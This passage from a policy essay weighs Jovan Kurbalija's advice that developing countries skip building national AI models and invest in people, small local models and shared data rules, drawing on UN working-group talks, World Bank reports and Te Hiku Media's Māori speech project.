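His claim about the two governments is too strong. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users in the EU reasons when they remove content and to handle complaints. It also lets users take a dispute to an independent body. Serbia is outside the EU, so the man could not rely on it. The EU has this power because 27 countries made one set of rules for a market that YouTube doesn't want to lose. A small country that wants redress for its citizens may do better by sharing rules with other countries than by insisting on its own.

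The official in Belgrade is in a similar position. Serbia's data protection law is modelled on the EU's, so people there have a legal right to have their personal data deleted. That right helps them only if a Serbian regulator can make an American company comply.

### The UN talks on data

In January 2026, Kurbalija predicted a year of many meetings and little progress. The UN's work on data has mostly fitted that description.

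The main forum is the CSTD working group, which has 27 government members and 27 from business, civil society, universities and the technical community. According to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, the group agreed in July 2025 to divide its work into principles, interoperability, sharing the benefits of data, and cross-border flows. It decides by consensus, and when members cannot agree, the chair describes the dispute in a note that must not present either side as the majority.

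The members disagreed from the first meeting about the group's purpose. The United States argued that data governance belongs at the national level, in keeping with state sovereignty, and that the group should share information and build skills rather than write universal principles. MacFeely has heard many countries say a national plan is enough, and he calls this "a very reassuring fallacy" because so much of their data goes straight to the cloud. The American position makes more sense for the United States, whose companies run much of that cloud, than for a country whose data sits on those companies' servers.

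By September 2025 the group had collected written views on all four subjects. The 25 contributions on cross-border flows listed existing tools, such as the EU's rules for transferring personal data and trade agreements that limit localisation. They also described conflicting regulations and a shortage of skills and infrastructure, especially in developing countries. The contributions on interoperability included a warning that aligning national rules could lower data protection standards and help companies that already dominate the market.

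The timetable has since slipped. The group had planned its sixth meeting for April 2026, but UNCTAD lists it for June, and UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* dates the eighth to 4 and 5 November. UN CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025) requires the group to submit its report, which will not bind any state, to the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, whose chief executive is a vice-chair of the group, quotes an early draft that calls for "coordinated governance approaches" to data and AI. The Partnership itself describes data governance as "foundational to, yet distinct from" governing AI.

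Agreement at the UN has also become harder to reach. Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus in 2024. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The vote was about AI rather than data, but many of the same governments will have to decide what to do with the data report. They are also due to review the Compact in 2027, and Schoemaker warns that a little-noticed decision about its scope could settle much of the outcome in advance.

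Smaller groups of countries are moving faster. The EU and Canada made substantial progress on data flows and privacy in trade talks in June 2026 (MLex, *EU, Canada make progress on cross-border data flows*, 2026). CNA's *Singapore-China ties* (2026) describes a draft guide to help companies with contracts and data protection laws when they move data between China and South-East Asia. Such deals often aim for what the OECD calls "data free flow with trust", meaning that data can cross a border and keep the protection it had at home (the OECD's *Fostering cross-border data flows with trust* surveys attempts to achieve this). But countries left out of the negotiations may have to accept the results later.

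### The costs of keeping data apart

Separate rules for each country are expensive to follow. If Serbia, Kenya and Switzerland each required local storage, the summariser's provider would need servers and lawyers in all three. A very large company can spread that cost over millions of customers, but a small competitor may have to give up a market, so localisation can protect the companies it was meant to restrain. Some services also work less well with data from only one country. For example, a bank is more likely to catch fraud that moves between countries if it can compare payments in all of them.

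Fragmentation might also make conflict over AI more likely. If the United States, China and Europe train their systems on separate data and run them on separate clouds, each will know less about the others' capabilities and lose less by cutting them off. But dependence causes conflict too, because a government that relies on a foreign provider has to worry that the provider's home country will use that reliance against it. It isn't obvious which danger is greater.

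Kurbalija has answered part of this case. When Pilar Rodriguez, the youth coordinator of Spain's Internet Governance Forum, asked at the IGF whether national control of AI would lead to fragmentation, he replied that it depends on what "fragmentation" means. He thinks adapting AI to India, South Africa or Norway is fine, provided that common standards let the systems exchange what they have learned. This addresses incompatible systems but not the cost of storing data in three places, and he did not discuss the risk of conflict. In January 2026, though, he predicted that governments would increasingly treat technology as a matter of national security, which would make them less willing to share data or weights.

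## What does Kurbalija advise developing countries to do?

Kurbalija thinks a government that fears depending on foreign AI would waste its money by building its own large language model. In the January 2026 webinar that Digital Watch transcribed, he imagined himself as prime minister of Ruritania, a small fictional country, and said he would spend more on schools, preserving knowledge and creating open-source platforms locally. When people at AI meetings complain that their country has no model, he answers "who cares?", since even Apple had slowed work on its own.

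He introduced this as the good news in a mostly gloomy forecast. He said a slow start could be "a blessing". The leading countries have spent heavily on hardware, which he considers the wrong priority, and a country that starts slowly can avoid doing the same and invest in its people first. The Digital Watch Observatory's *Weekly #244 Looking ahead* (2026), a Diplo newsletter, gives the same advice to small countries in general.

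This argument has some merit. Many African countries went straight to mobile phones without building much of a landline network, so they avoided laying a lot of copper wire. But they gained by buying phones once phones were cheap, and would have gained nothing by waiting longer. Schools are also a slow investment, since a child who starts school in Ruritania this year will probably not look for a job until about 2040.

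### The AI Pareto paradox

Kurbalija bases his complaint about hardware spending on what he calls the "AI Pareto paradox". He said that 80 per cent of AI investment goes into hardware and brings 20 per cent of the impact, while the other 20 per cent of investment brings 80 per cent. The name comes from Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who noticed that about a fifth of the population owned about four-fifths of the land. Kurbalija credited Pareto with the broader rule about investment and results, but later management writers came up with it.

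Taken literally, the ratio means that each dollar spent on hardware would buy a quarter of a unit of impact (20 divided by 80), while each dollar spent on anything else would buy four units (80 divided by 20), or 16 times as much. Kurbalija did not say how he would measure impact or where the spending figures came from, so the ratio is a rule of thumb. He offered it in eTrade for all's *Forecast 2026*, a playful exercise in which participants were invited to bet an imaginary budget of 100 units on what would shape AI.

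Lichtenberg (2025) reported a similar complaint in *Fortune* from Deloitte's chief technology officer, who said that companies put 93 per cent of their AI budgets into technology and 7 per cent into the people who are supposed to use it. Deloitte sells advice on this problem. Its figure covers company budgets rather than all investment, and it does not measure what either share achieves.

Even an accurate ratio would not show how Ruritania should spend its next dollar, because the benefit of each kind of spending depends on the other. For example, a nurse who has taken an excellent AI course will not benefit from it if she has no working phone.

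Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) revisits a well-known counterargument. In a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods that use more computing power keep beating methods that rely on human expertise. In chess, for example, brute-force search on special hardware beat programs that relied on chess knowledge. Sutton was writing about how researchers build AI, so his argument counts against Kurbalija's claim that more hardware no longer helps, but not against training the nurse.

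A simpler reason Ruritania can ignore hardware is that companies in the United States and China spend billions on it, and some of them then publish their models' weights. The advice to skip the hardware race could therefore be right even if the race is worthwhile for those companies. But following that advice also leaves Ruritania relying on them to keep publishing.

### Is AI a commodity?

Kurbalija says that AI has become a commodity. At the IGF in June 2025 he cited 434 large language models in China alone, according to Digital Watch's transcript, and by January 2026 he put the world total at close to a thousand. These counts show that AI has many sellers, but a commodity is a product that is much the same whoever sells it, and the counts don't show that.

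A better measure for Ruritania is how many good models it could download. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) counted 308 notable AI models published between 2022 and June 2025. About half had open weights, and a quarter had both open weights and open training code. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. This strongly supports Kurbalija, because Ruritania can get a model for free that is far better than any it could build.

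The commodity claim is weaker for language. About 19 per cent of people speak English, but the World Bank found that English accounts for 45 per cent of web addresses and 56 per cent of the open datasets on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Having many models to choose from doesn't help a farmer much if none of them works well in the farmer's language. Some Indian systems translate the question into English and the answer back again, which adds errors and computing costs and loses nuance.

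Ruritania might still want a small model of its own. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the World Bank's 2026 report on AI and development, told The National (2026) that models trained from scratch on local languages and dialects now do better in those languages than some other models.

| Option | What Ruritania would need | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a closed model | Internet access and money for fees | The provider can raise the price or withdraw the service |
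| Run an open-weight model as it is | A server or good phones, and a few technicians | The model may handle Ruritanian badly |
| Adapt an open-weight model | The same, plus local data and people who can train and test models | Staff must repeat much of the work when a better model appears |
| Train a small model for the national language | A large collection of text or speech, specialists and rented computing power | The model will be weaker at general tasks |
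| Train a leading general model | Enormous computing power and top researchers | Few countries can afford it |

Kurbalija's "who cares?" is a good answer to a minister who wants the last option, which the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) also describes as out of reach for most developing countries in the near term. But the answer is too quick for a minister who is asking about the fourth option.

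### Can a small model do the job?

A model's size matters because a phone or computer has to hold its weights in memory. A model with 4 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes about 2 gigabytes, so it fits on many ordinary phones. One with 400 billion weights takes about 200 gigabytes and needs specialised machines. Small models generally know less and reason less well, but one may be enough for a health worker who wants a treatment guideline in the local language.

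The World Bank now takes a similar view. In its *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), chief economist Indermit Gill said that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. *World Bank backs ‘small AI’ for developing countries* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bank's Paschal Donohoe also argued for compact models that run on phones in local languages.

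UNDP's *Why the future of AI is also local* notes that running AI locally also saves money when people ask many small questions, because nobody has to pay a cloud provider for each one. Its examples include solar-powered microphones that listen for illegal activity in remote forests. By 2022 the organisation behind them, Rainforest Connection, had sent alerts in 22 countries. That system does one narrow job, which is where small AI works best, so it is weaker evidence for Kurbalija's idea of a personal AI that extends its owner's thinking.

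### Have large models stopped improving?

Kurbalija's third premise was that large models had plateaued. "You can add more NVIDIA cards, but you won't get better inference," he said in January 2026, referring to the leading make of AI chip.

Evidence from the rest of the year went against this prediction. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported in November 2026 that public models reach up to 27 hours and that the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of METR's tasks involve software, but models have also improved at other work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is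 at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2.

Kurbalija could reply that these gains came from better training methods rather than more chips. That may be partly true, but he also said that the models themselves were "not getting substantively better", and these gains show that they were. The same results count against the commodity claim for difficult work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21 per cent in Anthropic's table, so a customer with a hard project would not treat the two models as interchangeable.

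Rapid progress in AI strengthens his case against building a national model, because anything Ruritania trained at great expense would soon look out of date. But it weakens his case for a slow start. Ruritania could take ten years over its schools and then catch up in one step if AI had stopped improving, but at the current pace it falls further behind each year it waits.

The World Bank agrees with Kurbalija about large models but disagrees about speed. Gill said that developing countries "must hurry". The bank estimates that AI could make 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7 per cent in rich ones. It puts only 4.5 per cent of jobs in developing countries at risk of automation, against 14.2 per cent in rich ones. If that is right, poor countries have nearly as much to gain from AI as rich ones and less to lose, so they would lose out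 by waiting. Yet in early 2025, according to the bank, fewer than 1 per cent of internet users in low-income countries used generative AI, compared with nearly a quarter in high-income countries.

### Bottom-up AI in practice

Kurbalija has been recommending local AI for some time. According to the summary in Digital Watch Observatory's *Bottom-up AI and the right to be humanly imperfect* (2023), a session at that year's IGF encouraged foreign ministries to develop their own AI systems from their knowledge and experience, partly because small countries have too few diplomats for the volume of work.

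In June 2025 Kurbalija said that Diplo's record for building an AI agent was four minutes and 34 seconds, but in January 2026 he said that a good one takes at least two months, and probably much longer. The second figure is more useful to a ministry. Most of the extra time goes into tasks like collecting documents, correcting them and checking the answers with people who know the subject. Diplo teaches this work through an apprenticeship in which students learn about AI by building it.

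His most detailed proposals are for Switzerland, but developing countries could afford to copy them. Digital Watch Observatory's *How Switzerland can shape AI in 2026* lists apprenticeships, small grants for communities that want to build AI tools, and a plan to turn libraries, post offices and community centres into places where people can learn about AI.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows what a community can do with its own language. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people contributed some 300 hours of speech within ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to train software that transcribes Māori, and by 2024 it reported that the software was 92 per cent accurate. The New Zealand government granted the wider language project NZ$13 million over seven years. Te Hiku keeps the recordings and licenses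 them only for uses that benefit Māori.

The project worked, and it cost very little compared with a large data centre. But it had a rich government's support and volunteers who cared deeply about saving their language. It also could not keep Māori out of other companies' models, because Te Hiku controls only its own recordings. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022, on audio from the web that included more than a thousand hours labelled as Māori.

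The World Bank is more doubtful about paying for this kind of work. It warns in its 2025 report that datasets for some small languages may never repay their cost, especially if young people are switching to English. Funding only languages with a secure future is a reasonable investment rule, but a funder who followed it would have rejected Te Hiku's work, which aimed partly to stop young people from switching.

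### What other voices from developing countries want

Mlindi Mashologu, the South African official who spoke alongside Kurbalija at the IGF, put more weight on rules. Mashologu said South Africa is building its AI policy on existing agreements, including the African Union's data policy framework, and that no single set of rules will suit every country or industry. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers needs different rules from a farm that uses it to plan irrigation. Mashologu also wants people to be able to find out how an AI system reached a decision that affects them, and favours "sandboxes", in which companies test a product under a regulator's supervision.

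Kurbalija mentioned "different governance" at the end of his advice to Ruritania but did not say what it should contain. Mashologu's list would supply much of the missing detail. Even with good schools, a country that imports most of its AI still has to decide what its banks and police may do with it.

Jhalak Kakkar, an Indian researcher on the same panel, asked more of rich countries. Kakkar recalled that the 2005 Tunis summit had called for technology transfer to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and said that much less had come of this than of training and digital literacy. Kakkar wants countries to get help building local AI industries from the beginning, open platforms for datasets, and an "AI commons" of shared resources. One reason is that imported tools can be poorly suited to local conditions. A diagnostic system from an American cancer hospital may give poor advice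 in an Indian clinic, where patients are different and many of the tests and treatments it recommends may be unavailable.

Kakkar disagrees with Kurbalija about who should act. Ruritania's prime minister can follow Kurbalija's advice without anyone's permission, whereas Kakkar's proposals need money and cooperation from governments that have promised both before. But countries that share a dataset can do things that Ruritania can't do alone. Swahili speakers live in Kenya, Tanzania and several neighbouring countries, and it would be wasteful for each government to pay for its own recordings. The drawback of an open commons is that the largest AI companies can use it too, unless its licence forbids it.

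### When the basics are missing

Kurbalija's advice assumes that Ruritania has something to build on, but many countries have very little. In Digital Watch Observatory's *Day 0 Event #257 Enhancing Data Governance in the Public Sector* (2025), Nancy Kanasa, who leads the Papua New Guinea government's work on data governance, described scattered records, inconsistent practice and shortages of money and staff. In June 2025 the country's only online government service was the police clearance certificate. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack reliable internet. Spending on schools is still good advice, but in these places the money may have to go first to electricity, such as solar panels.

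Luca Belli, a Brazilian law professor at the same session, said that more than 150 countries have data protection laws, but that these laws achieve little without investment. They also need companies, researchers and campaigners to help put them into practice.

These shortages also weaken a country's bargaining position with AI companies. Suppose Ruritania refuses to let a foreign company use its health records unless the company lowers its prices. The threat works only if the company wants the records, cannot get similar ones elsewhere and believes that Ruritania can manage without its product. A company won't want a small country's patchy records, and it won't believe that a country without computers or engineers can manage without its product. Local data by itself therefore brings little bargaining power. Open-weight models would give Ruritania an alternative to the company's product,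 provided it has people who can run them. Joining with its neighbours would help it offer records that the company wants.

In CIVICUS's *AI governance*, Tunisian policy adviser Lobna Jeribi says that countries with weak public data supply raw material to foreign AI companies but have little say over the rules. These countries' records also leave out people such as informal workers and undocumented migrants, so an AI system that relies on those records will overlook them too. She recommends strengthening the public institutions that collect and look after data.

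That is hard to reconcile with Kurbalija's view that data is just an ingredient and that the real contest is over knowledge. His view may be true for a foreign ministry with well-kept files. But a government without a reliable register of births cannot work out how many school places it will need in five years, and a local AI system with all of its officials' knowledge will not be able to work it out either.
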